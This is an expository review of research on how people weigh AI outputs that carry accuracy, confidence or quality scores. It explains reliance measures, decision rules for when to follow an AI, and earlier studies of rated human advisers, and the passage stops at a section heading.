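# How people weigh AI outputs that carry an accuracy, capability or quality score

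## What the scores are and how reliance on them is measured

Many AI systems give a score with their answers, such as the share of test questions the system got right, its confidence in a particular answer, or a quality rating from a second model. The score is meant to help people decide how much to rely on the answer. Experiments have tested whether it does, mostly in psychology and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

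Suppose a reviewer checks fault reports that an AI system drafts. One report blames a breakdown on a part from a supplier, and a line at the top reads "this system is 90% accurate". The reviewer has read the same records and thinks something else caused the breakdown. Whether she should defer to the report depends on what the 90% is a percentage of, where the figure came from, and how often she is right about such cases.

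### Kinds of score

The 90% is a system-level score, which is one figure for a whole AI system. Another example is a benchmark result, a system's mark on a standard test set. A system-level score is the same for every report the system writes, so it cannot help the reviewer tell a sound report from a weak one. An item-level score applies to a single output, such as "confidence in this conclusion: 70%".

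Scores also differ in where they come from. Some come from running the system on cases with known answers, kept out of its training, and counting how many it gets right. Even when counted honestly, the score may not match the system's accuracy on the cases at hand, and test sets can contain faulty questions. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, built four models that predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wants to see a date again. On 500 held-out participants, the models scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The researchers then picked forty events on which all four models made identical predictions, and arranged them so that 80% of the first twenty predictions a person saw were correct. The four scores were true, but none matched the accuracy people saw in those twenty cases. Stated accuracy is the figure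 people are told, and observed accuracy is the share of correct outputs they see, or hear about, while using the system.

Other scores are a model's estimates of its own work. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, note that the raw confidence scores of machine-learning models are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they do not match how often the predictions are right. Across forty prediction tasks in their own materials, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.64 for a neural network but only 0.18 to 0.28 for three other models, too weak to be statistically reliable on so few tasks. In the second half of their experiment, every participant saw the same twenty yes-or-no predictions, sixteen of them right. Half the groups saw confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.8 and the other half saw scores between 0.8 and 1, because the scores came from different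 models.

A grade from a second model is also an estimate, and it carries that model's errors unless someone checks it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, had three language models sort 1,339 reported AI incidents by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checking. They required all three models to agree, and one researcher validated the ratings. A reader who sees only a quality grade on a report usually has no such check available.

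### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief about how reliable a system is, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. Yin and colleagues had participants rate their trust in a model's predictions from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it"). Reliance is what the person does with an output, whether they follow it, adjust towards it or reject it.

People can rely on a system they don't trust much. A reviewer may think the system mediocre and still sign off its reports because forty more are waiting. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust guides the intention to rely, but the wish to save time, cut workload or avoid risk also shapes what people do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions, students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, apparently because social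 barriers kept them from going to the experts. Interviews can reveal such a pattern but don't measure its size well.

A study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses. Rechkemmer and Yin recorded four measures of trust from 1,224 laypeople. Among those whose model got 55% of the first twenty tasks right, high confidence scores raised people's belief in a prediction's correctness by about 7 percentage points. The same scores had no detectable effect on trust ratings, and any effect on how often people changed their answers was small enough to be due to chance.

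Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that questionnaire ratings should be kept separate from measures of behaviour, since someone can report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them. They searched for studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, and 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. Twenty of the 22 also collected subjective ratings.

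### Judging before and after the advice

To measure how an AI output changes a person's judgement, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing it. Psychologists call the usual procedure the judge-advisor system. The person studies a case and answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which follows this order, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, picked out the features the AI had highlighted, as a check that they had read the explanation, and answered again. Twenty of the 22 studies in the 2026 review used this kind of sequence. Four showed the advice together with the case, some of them as one part of a larger project.

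*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) points out that unless participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can't tell whether they relied on the AI or would have given the same final answer anyway. Cases where the participant's first answer matches the AI's add little information about reliance. In a small pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of ten students changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, so the main experiment showed the AI's advice only when it contradicted the participant. Asking for a first answer makes the task less realistic, because reviewers at work often read the AI's conclusion before forming their own.

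Where answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the reviewer first thinks that a fault affected 200 customers, the AI report puts it at 300, and she settles on 240. She has moved 40 of the 100 customers between the two figures, so her weight on the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. If she averages the two figures according to how precise she thinks each is, a formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) implies that she treats the AI's figure as two-thirds as precise as her own (0.4 ÷ 0.6). The weight is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had offered 202 and the reviewer had moved to 210, her weight would be 5, and we could infer very little about the AI from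 that. It is also worth checking how a study writes the fraction, because Raees and Papangelis invert it in their appendix, where 0.4 would become 2.5.

For yes-or-no answers, Yin and colleagues defined two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Suppose the reviewer handles twenty reports. Her first answer matches the AI's on fifteen, which she leaves unchanged, and she switches on two of the other five. Her agreement fraction is 17/20, or 0.85, and her switch fraction is 2/5, or 0.4. A colleague whose first answers match on only ten reports, and who switches on seven of the other ten, has the same agreement fraction even though he switched to the AI's answer far more often. His switch fraction is 0.7.

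### Overreliance and underreliance

Neither fraction depends on who was right. Overreliance, in its plainest sense, is following an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Suppose the AI was right on sixteen of the reviewer's twenty reports and she rejected three of its conclusions. If those three were all wrong, she accepted one of its four errors and finished with nineteen correct answers. If they were all right, she accepted all four errors and finished with thirteen, fewer than the AI alone. Her agreement fraction is 0.85 and her switch fraction 0.4 in both cases.

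Even a count of the AI errors that a reviewer accepts can mislead, because the reviewer would have made some of the same mistakes unaided. A stricter approach is to record the reviewer's answer before showing the AI's, then count only the cases where the two differ and one is right. In a yes-or-no task, that leaves four possibilities, because either the reviewer or the AI is right at first, and the reviewer then either keeps the first answer or switches.

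| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switched to the AI's | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switched to the AI's | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |

Raees and Papangelis credit two measures of reliance to Max Schemmer and colleagues, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses them. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who accepts three of four good corrections but rejects only two of five bad ones scores 0.75 on the first measure and 0.4 on the second. Of the 22 reviewed studies, ten take this approach, ten compare only the person's final answer with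 the AI's, and two look at how far a technology dominates its user. Thirteen of the studies measure overreliance and eight measure underreliance, so the literature is better able to detect people following AI too much than too little.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. If a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and accepts the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, that is sensible, but the outcome-based definition counts it as overreliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Two loan applications may also be identical on paper and get the same AI recommendation, after which one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the AI then counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the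 person followed the AI when it could be *expected* to do better. Overreliance then means following a system more than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means following it less. Their standard seems right for judging people, but counting accepted errors is still useful because those errors do the damage, provided researchers state which definition they are using.

How much people should follow an AI of a given accuracy requires its own calculation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when their answers differ, which is what the switch fraction estimates. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and split the person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.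 Discrimination is the ability to tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones, and discrimination loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

If a reviewer disagrees with an AI on ten cases and the AI is right on seven, a reviewer who could tell perfectly when the AI was right would switch to its answer on exactly those seven. Another reviewer might also switch seven times, but on four of the AI's right answers and all three of its wrong ones, and end with four correct answers out of ten. She followed the AI as often as the ideal reviewer did, so her shortfall comes entirely from failing to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

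Something close to this happened in an experiment with law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected overreliance, and participants did accept the AI's answers more often than the ideal. But this explained little of their shortfall in performance, most of which came from misjudging which answers to accept. The ideal is estimated from the experiment's own data and is probably generous, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate did not change their conclusions. If they are right, a display that only made people follow the AI less often would have helped these participants little.

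### Calibrated scores and uncalibrated use

A score is calibrated when it matches how often the outputs are correct, so that about 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. A person can still use a perfectly calibrated score badly. Suppose the AI marks 100 reports at 60% and another 100 at 95%, and 60 of the first group and 95 of the second are correct. A reviewer who accepts 78 from each group accepts 156 reports in total, almost exactly the number that are correct (155), so her overall reliance looks well judged. But she has accepted at least 18 wrong reports from the first group and rejected at least 17 correct ones from the second.

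Such a reviewer may have misread the numbers or understood them and not acted on them, and any remedy depends on which. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or the joint performance of person and AI.

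### What different studies can show

Randomised experiments give the clearest answer to whether a score changes behaviour. Yin and colleagues showed people the same predictions with different stated accuracies, so they could attribute differences in switching to the stated figure. Older experiments with rated human advisers and with alarms help show whether a pattern is specific to AI. In other experiments, people choose among rated systems, a decision that comes before any single piece of advice. Theory provides the standard for judging whether people follow advice too much or too little. Studies of professionals and of systems in use are closer to real stakes, but the score is seldom the only thing that varies in them. Pooled analyses can show whether a result holds across tasks, but they average over dissimilar ones. Trials of remedies test whether changing what people see or do improves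 their use of the score.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from people who have little in common with the reviewer. In the set that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 of 22 studies used novices, seven simulated the AI, and many gave people tasks unrelated to anything they knew about. Most tasks were classifications with one correct answer. Her fault report may be only partly correct, with the right cause but the wrong date, and it isn't obvious how measures based on accepting or rejecting an answer would count that.

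## How much weight a score deserves in theory

Suppose the reviewer has to decide whether a supplier's part caused each breakdown. Working alone, she is right 70% of the time, and the AI system is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so knowing whether she is right about a case doesn't help predict whether the AI is. They are then both right in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They disagree in the other 38%, which consists of the 24% of all cases where only the AI is right and the 14% where only she is. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time (0.24 ÷ 0.38).

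If she can't tell which disagreements the AI gets wrong, she should take its answer in all of them, which makes her right 80% of the time. If she takes it in only 80% of disagreements, to match the system's overall accuracy, she is right 78% of the time. If she takes it in 63% of them, to match how often the AI is right when they disagree, she is right about 76% of the time. Each time she keeps her own answer in a disagreement, she has a 37% chance of being right instead of a 63% chance. People in older experiments often matched their response rate to a source's reliability anyway.

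If the AI is right only 60% of the time, it is right in just 39% of disagreements (0.18 ÷ 0.46), so she should never switch to its answer.

### The step rule

Both results follow from one formula, which applies when a person has no way of telling good advice from bad beyond her own first answer:

final accuracy = own accuracy + switch fraction × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy)

Switching to the AI's answer helps on average if the AI is more accurate than she is, and hurts if it is less accurate. The best switch fraction therefore jumps from 0 to 1 where the AI's accuracy passes her own.

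The rule doesn't require the reviewer's and the AI's errors to be independent. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The share of cases in which only the AI is right equals its accuracy minus the share in which both are right, and the share in which only the reviewer is right equals her accuracy minus that same overlap. The difference between these two shares is therefore the gap between the two accuracies, whatever the overlap. Suppose she and the AI tend to err on the same cases, so that both are right in 65% of cases instead of 56%. Then only the AI is right in 15% of cases, and only she is right in 5%. The AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, which are about half as common as before, and always switching to its answer still raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%. Depending on the overlap, an 80% accurate AI could be right in anywhere from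 60% to 100% of its disagreements with a 70% accurate reviewer.

Under a step rule, our reviewer should follow a 75% system as fully as a 95% one and ignore a 65% one, which will seem odd to anyone who expects people to respond smoothly to a score. She loses 5 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring the 75% system and 25 by ignoring the 95% one, so hesitating over a system about as good as she is does little harm. She can also misread a percentage, for example through the distortions that economists describe with a probability weighting function, and still make the right choice as long as the misread figure stays on the same side of her own accuracy.

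Experimental data can show a smooth curve even if every participant follows the rule. If participants' own accuracies were spread evenly between 60% and 80%, and each of them followed the rule perfectly, three-quarters of them would always switch to a system that is 75% accurate and the rest never would. The group's average switch fraction would be about 0.75, although nobody switched three-quarters of the time.

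### Telling good advice from bad

The reviewer may do better than by applying the step rule to all cases together if she knows something about individual cases. Suppose half her cases are clear, and she gets 90% of those right, while the other half are murky and she can only guess. Her average is still 70%. If the AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds, she should apply the step rule to each kind separately, keeping her own answer on the clear cases and taking the AI's on the murky ones. She would then be right 85% of the time, more often than either she or the AI would be alone.

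Odds express this more generally. Suppose that the supplier's part causes half of all breakdowns, and that the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not the part is the cause. When it attributes a breakdown to the part, the odds are four to one that it is right. She should overrule it only if her own evidence points the other way more strongly than four to one. If they disagree on a clear case, she should overrule the AI because her evidence is worth nine to one, but on a murky case her evidence is worth nothing and she should follow the AI. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes the same policy for people who work with automatic detectors. Their best strategy is to use two thresholds, and to require less evidence of a signal after an alert than without one.

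The reviewer can use confidence scores on single outputs to decide which answers to follow. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) analyzed a person who switches to the AI's answer only when the AI's accuracy, at the confidence it reports, is at least as high as the person's own. They found that a less accurate AI can be the better assistant if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. For example, one system might be right 80% of the time and mark every answer 80%, while another is right only 75% of the time but marks half its answers 98% and half 52%, and is right at those rates. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of being right on each case, she reaches 80% with the more accurate system. With the other, she follows the answers marked 98%, keeps her own on the rest, and reaches 84%. The advantage disappears if she is only guessing, because her own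 answers are then no better than the AI's low-confidence ones.

No real reviewer sorts advice this cleanly. To describe partial success, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate is another name for relative AI reliance, how often a person switches when she was wrong and the AI is right, and the false alarm rate is how often she switches when it is the other way round. If she leaves her answer alone whenever the two agree, and errors are independent, our example becomes:

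final accuracy = 70% + 24% × hit rate − 14% × false alarm rate

The two rates depend on discrimination and bias. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the rates after each is converted to a position on a bell curve. Bias is a general lean towards accepting or rejecting advice, whatever its quality. The table applies the formula to reviewers who differ in both. Weak discrimination is a d′ of about 0.5, strong discrimination is a d′ of 1.5, and "best lean" is the bias that gives the best results at each level of discrimination.

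| Reviewer (70% alone, with an 80% AI) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Weak discrimination, no lean | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Weak discrimination, best lean | 91% | 79% | 81% |
| Strong discrimination, no lean | 77% | 23% | 85% |
| Strong discrimination, best lean | 87% | 35% | 86% |

To beat this AI, the reviewer has to reject its wrong answers at least 1.7 times as often as its right ones (0.24 ÷ 0.14). A reviewer with weak discrimination and no lean falls just short, and would do better to accept every answer. She can still improve on the AI, but only if she rarely overrules it. For a reviewer with strong discrimination, the lean hardly matters. Berger and colleagues conclude more generally that a neutral lean is best when person and AI are about equally accurate, and that otherwise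 people should lean towards whichever is more accurate.

Berger and colleagues also measured how often people adopt opposing advice when it is right and when it is wrong, while testing an alternative in which a second person settles disagreements. They used ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. People adopted opposing advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. In our example, those rates would produce a final accuracy of about 75%, halfway between the results of ignoring the AI and always following it. The AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so on average people switched too little. But this varied considerably between tasks. On hotel reviews, where people scored 51% and the AI 87%, people would have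 gained by following it more. On book reviews, where people scored 88% and the AI 84%, only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have helped much. The rates are partly inferred, because in four of the datasets different people worked with and without the AI, and Berger and colleagues had to compare the groups.

### Splitting the shortfall

Guo and colleagues make the same distinction in units of performance, splitting a person's shortfall into reliance loss and discrimination loss. Their decision-theoretic framework compares the person's actual performance with three other levels. The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it. The benchmark is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the person sees and picks the likelier answer each time. The constrained ideal falls between them, and belongs to a decision-maker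 who chooses perfectly which cases to follow the AI on but has to follow it exactly as often as the person did. Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained ideal, and discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained ideal and the person. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most a person could gain from combining the two sources case by case.

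We can apply this to the reviewer with clear and murky cases. Over 200 cases, half of each kind, she and the AI disagree on 26 clear cases and 50 murky ones, 76 in total. The baseline is 80% accuracy. The ideal reviewer switches to the AI's answer on the 50 murky disagreements, a reliance level of 66%, and reaches the benchmark of 85%. If the real reviewer instead switches on a random half of the disagreements, 38 in all, she reaches 75%. An ideal reviewer limited to 38 switches would make them all on murky cases and reach 81.4%. The real reviewer therefore falls ten points short of the benchmark, with 3.6 points due to reliance loss and 6.4 to discrimination loss.

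She could recover points from the larger part without discriminating better. If she switched every time, she would reach 80%, a gain of five points. The framework takes the ideal reviewer's 66% as the appropriate reliance level, but that level suits only someone who can tell clear cases from murky ones. For someone who can't, the step rule applies and the right level is 100%. Guo and colleagues expect that efforts to reduce one kind of loss will usually affect the other.

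Reanalyses by Guo and colleagues show what their framework adds to a plain comparison of scores. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with help from an AI much more accurate than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have barely improved on always following the AI, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone. Participants who were told the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than those who saw heatmaps of influential words, and a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people distinguish cases, but it is unclear how it could, since the figure was the same for every review. The heatmaps may instead have misled people about particular reviews. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice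 brought their reliance closer to the ideal but slightly worsened their discrimination.

A person can pick the wrong cases because she misjudges the AI or because she misjudges herself, and the framework's discrimination loss does not separate these errors. The distinction matters for anyone designing a score, because a better display of the AI's accuracy would help only with the first.

### What a rate of reliance reveals about accuracy

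Many studies report only how often people went along with the AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how little that figure alone reveals. They count adherence as a share of all the AI's recommendations, including those a person would have agreed with anyway, so it resembles the agreement fraction more than the switch fraction. For yes-or-no tasks and an AI that beats chance, their results reduce to two limits:

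highest possible accuracy = 100% − the difference between adherence and the AI's accuracy

lowest possible accuracy = the difference between 100% and the sum of adherence and the AI's accuracy

If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its recommendations, her accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. It is 100% if she overrides only wrong recommendations and 40% if she overrides only right ones. If she picked her overrides at random, she could expect 58%. When the AI's accuracy and her adherence are both 90%, the range narrows to between 80% and 100%.

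"At random" is a lower standard here than in the step rule. A reviewer who never switches, and is right 70% of the time on her own, agrees with our 80% AI in 62% of cases. If she agreed with it at random in 62% of cases, she would be right only 57% of the time. Her 70% is higher, so by this measure she shows discrimination, although she ignored the AI and used only her own knowledge of the task.

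Following an AI too little also limits accuracy more than following it too much. Someone who follows fewer than 80% of the recommendations of an AI that is 90% accurate can't match its accuracy, because she overrides it in more than 20 cases out of 100 and at most ten of those overrides can be right. Someone who follows 95% can still beat the AI if most of her overrides are right.

The same arithmetic shows that accuracy can improve even when people get no better at spotting the AI's errors. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a random half of the recommendations from an AI that is right 70% of the time, and who are therefore right half the time. One new display cuts adherence to 30% and raises accuracy to 60%. Another raises adherence to 90% and also brings accuracy to 60%. With the first display, people catch all of the AI's errors but also reject many correct recommendations.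 With the second, every override is a mistake, and accuracy rises only because people override so rarely. An experiment that reported only accuracy would make the two displays look equally good.

### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, the reviewer can settle between her figure and the AI's, and the step disappears. Take again the fault that she thinks affected 200 customers and the AI puts at 300. Her estimates typically miss by 60 customers and the AI's by 30, and neither tends to be too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the average with the smallest expected squared error weights each figure by the other's error variance, which is the typical miss squared:

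weight on the AI = her variance ÷ (her variance + the AI's variance) = 3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 900) = 0.8

She should settle on 280. Estimates made this way would typically be off by about 27 customers, slightly less than the AI alone. If she moved only to 240, a weight of 0.4, she would typically be off by 38.

The less accurate party's estimate should still get some weight, because independent errors partly cancel. If the figures were reversed, so that her estimates missed by 30, she should still move a fifth of the way to the AI's. A yes-or-no answer can't be moved part of the way, which is why a reviewer with 70% accuracy and nothing else to go on should never switch to the answer of an AI with 60% accuracy. A modest weight of advice can therefore be exactly right in a numerical task, but a middling switch fraction in a yes-or-no task is justified only if the person has some skill at picking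 the cases in which to switch.

Shared errors change the weights. Both figures may come from the same incomplete outage log, for instance, and then both will be too low together. If their errors have a covariance C, the formula becomes:

weight on the AI = (her variance − C) ÷ (her variance + the AI's variance − 2C)

With a correlation of 0.25 between the errors, C is 450 and the AI's weight rises from 0.8 to 0.875. The typical miss is now 29, so including her own estimate barely improves the result. At a correlation of 0.5 the AI's weight reaches 1, and she should drop her own estimate. When she and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight stays at one half however correlated their errors are, though averaging helps less as the correlation rises. If two figures come from the same log, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

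A reviewer who knows none of these quantities can reasonably fall back on a plain average of her own estimate and the AI's. Its expected squared error is at most the average of hers and the AI's, so in expectation it does no worse than the less accurate of the two. If their errors are independent, the plain average beats both as long as neither one's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's. But a label such as "90% accurate" doesn't give the AI's error variance, so the reviewer can't turn it into a weight unless she also learns how far off the AI's figures usually are.

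### Whether the score fits the case

Every rule so far assumes that the accuracies are known for the cases the reviewer is judging. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time overall, with 90% accuracy on routine faults, which are three-quarters of the total, and 50% on unusual ones. If she is right 70% of the time on both, she should follow it on the routine faults but not on the unusual ones. If she used only the overall figure, she would follow it on both. Splitting the cases helps only if she knows which kind she has and someone has measured the AI on that kind. Cases can also be split in many ways. The same report might concern a routine fault, in a new machine, at a site with poor records. The AI might have a different accuracy for each of these categories, and none of the formulas above can determine which one to use.

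Even a calibrated item-level score leaves part of this problem in place. Suppose the AI gives its answers on 200 reports a score of 95%, and 190 of them are correct. The reviewer agrees with 184 answers, all correct, and disagrees with 16, of which ten are wrong. The AI is right on only 38% of the reports where she disagrees, so she should keep her own answer on those despite the 95% score. The step rule still holds, since she is right on 194 of the 200 reports and the AI on 190. But she would need to know her accuracy on these 200 reports, and her overall accuracy of 70% is not a good estimate of it.

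In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability. They prove that a fixed rule for turning those probabilities into an answer is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the *worse* party only if it always defers to the same party, with an exception for cases where another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities lacks this guarantee, and so does siding with whoever is more confident, though such rules may still work well in many real settings. To know whether they work in a particular one, Peng and colleagues argue, people need either independent errors or data on how both parties' answers relate to the truth. A reviewer who seldom learns what caused a breakdown will have trouble collecting that data.

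## Earlier experiments with rated human advisers and alarms

Psychologists measured how people weigh rated sources decades before AI systems came with scores. In some of the earliest experiments, the sources were people who had inspected used cars, and the rating was a short description of how much they knew about engines.

### Sources described as expert or biased

Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, asked 50 students to estimate what cars were worth. For each car, the students saw the blue book value (a standard guide price based on factors such as model, year and mileage) and an estimate from a friend who had inspected and driven the car for half an hour. The friend was described as an ordinary driver, someone who had taken classes in car repair, or an expert mechanic. When the blue book value was $350 and the friend's estimate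 was $700, the students' average judgement was $449 for the driver, $525 for the friend who had taken classes and $592 for the mechanic. These averages were 28%, 50% and 69% of the way from the blue book value to the friend's estimate.

An averaging model describes these judgements well:

judged value = (book weight × book value + source weight × source's estimate) ÷ (book weight + source weight)

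Because the weights are divided by their sum, raising the source's weight lowers the influence of the blue book value. The students' judgements followed this pattern, which rules out a simpler model in which each piece of information adds a fixed amount. Birnbaum and colleagues found the same pattern when another 50 students rated how much they would like a person whom two acquaintances had described. The longer one acquaintance had known the person, the less the other's description counted.

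Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, also varied the source's possible bias by describing the person giving the estimate as a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or an independent. Across four experiments, 121 students each judged almost 300 combinations of prices and sources. Among the 70 students who estimated a fair price, an independent mechanic's estimate had a weight of 4.33, compared with 1 for the blue book value and 0.62 for an independent ordinary driver's estimate. When combined with the blue book value and a small weight for the students' initial impression, the mechanic's estimate had about 80% of the total weight, while the driver's had about 36%.

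Students dealt with bias partly by correcting the figure. They treated an estimate of $500 as if it were $538 when it came from the buyer's friend, who might want to talk the price down, and as $459 when it came from the seller's friend. They also gave a mechanic with a tie to either side a weight of only 2.6 to 2.8. Birnbaum and Stegner had considered three accounts of the correction, which differed on how a source's expertise should change the effect of its bias. If people adjust their final answer for bias, expertise should make no difference. If they treat bias as a separate piece of information, its effect should shrink as expertise rises. If they correct the source's figure before averaging it in, the effect should grow, because an expert's corrected figure has more weight. The third prediction held in all the experiments.

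Even a highly rated source had limited influence. In a fifth experiment, 60 students judged cars from several points of view. When they advised a buyer, and a source with very little expertise had valued the car at $300, a highly expert source's estimate of $650 didn't raise their average judgement above $550. We can't know whether the students were too cautious, because the cars were hypothetical and had no true value. For the same reason, Birnbaum and Stegner could show that students gave an independent mechanic seven times the weight of an independent driver, but couldn't show whether this was the right weighting.

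### Advice that competes with one's own opinion

Unlike the students judging cars, people in research on advice-taking usually have an estimate of their own to defend. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training in a judgement task, then stopped giving feedback and offered them advice. People took more advice from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the size of the difference. But they moved only about 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice, according to a later summary in Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004).

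Even experienced judges took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer attributed this to a reluctance to reject help completely, but it could also be good judgement, since a less accurate estimate can still deserve some weight. They also found that experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for any serious mistake rather than because they thought better of the adviser.

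Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion too much weight relative to other people's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, reported it in studies that varied the quality of the advice, where people followed good advisers more than poor ones but discounted both. *Seeking advice* calls this underweighting of advice the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. Bonaccio and Dalal had reviewed this research by 2006, and Kämmer, in *Behavioral and organizational research on advice-based decision making*, counts a further 143 empirical studies published between then and 2020.

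Yaniv shows how people discount advice and how much accuracy they lose by doing so. In his first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw another student's earlier estimate for each event and answered again. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In the paper's sample question, a student who has dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 learns that an adviser said 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the average of the two estimates would be almost exactly right.

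The average weight of advice was 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the students. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, which averaged 0.44. Few students consistently moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of answers and 0.7 or more in 22%. For the overall average to be 0.27, students must hardly have moved on average in the first group of answers.

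The advice still reduced the average error from 56 years to 45. If students had increased its weight by 0.17 every time, their errors would have shrunk by only another 3% to 6%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. So in this task most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, and weighting it badly did little harm. It would do more harm if the adviser were much better than the person receiving the advice.

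Students who knew more discounted the advice more, giving it a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. In a second study, with 48 students, Yaniv also varied how far the advice was from the student's first answer. The more knowledgeable students gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice 0.17. Distant advice may well be wrong, but when it is right it is the most useful correction. To test whether people could tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice, Yaniv gave 76 students in a third study artificial advice, half of it pointing towards the true date and half away from it. The more knowledgeable half gave the helpful advice an average weight of about 0.31 and the unhelpful advice about 0.23, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but not well.

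### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. This fits the finding that people with less knowledge, who presumably have fewer reasons to recall, follow advice more. He thinks a general wish to feel superior is a less likely explanation, because it wouldn't account for why people respond to the quality of advice and to the limits of their own knowledge.

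*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) compared two tasks. Participants either revised their own estimate after seeing someone else's or combined two other people's estimates, with the same feedback about past accuracy in both tasks. They often ignored the advice when revising but averaged when combining, so they evidently knew how to average. The experiment also tested two prominent explanations for the difference, one being that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for other people's. Neither adequately explained it.

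It is also unclear whether discounting advice is always an error. *Context of advice* points out that researchers use different standards for what counts as discounting. When the adviser is an expert, a person who weights the expert's estimate and their own equally is discounting, because the expert's deserves more than half the weight. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too readily can do serious harm. That could explain why they discount advice, but participants in these experiments would still have earned more by taking more of it.

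The weight of advice also doesn't measure how a good rating affects confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that when a high-quality adviser largely agrees with a person, the person's estimate barely changes but their confidence rises significantly. People already tend to be overconfident, so the agreement can make them more so. A reviewer whose diagnosis matches a highly rated report might stop checking sooner, and neither her weight of advice nor her switch fraction would show it.

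### How advisers gain and lose a reputation

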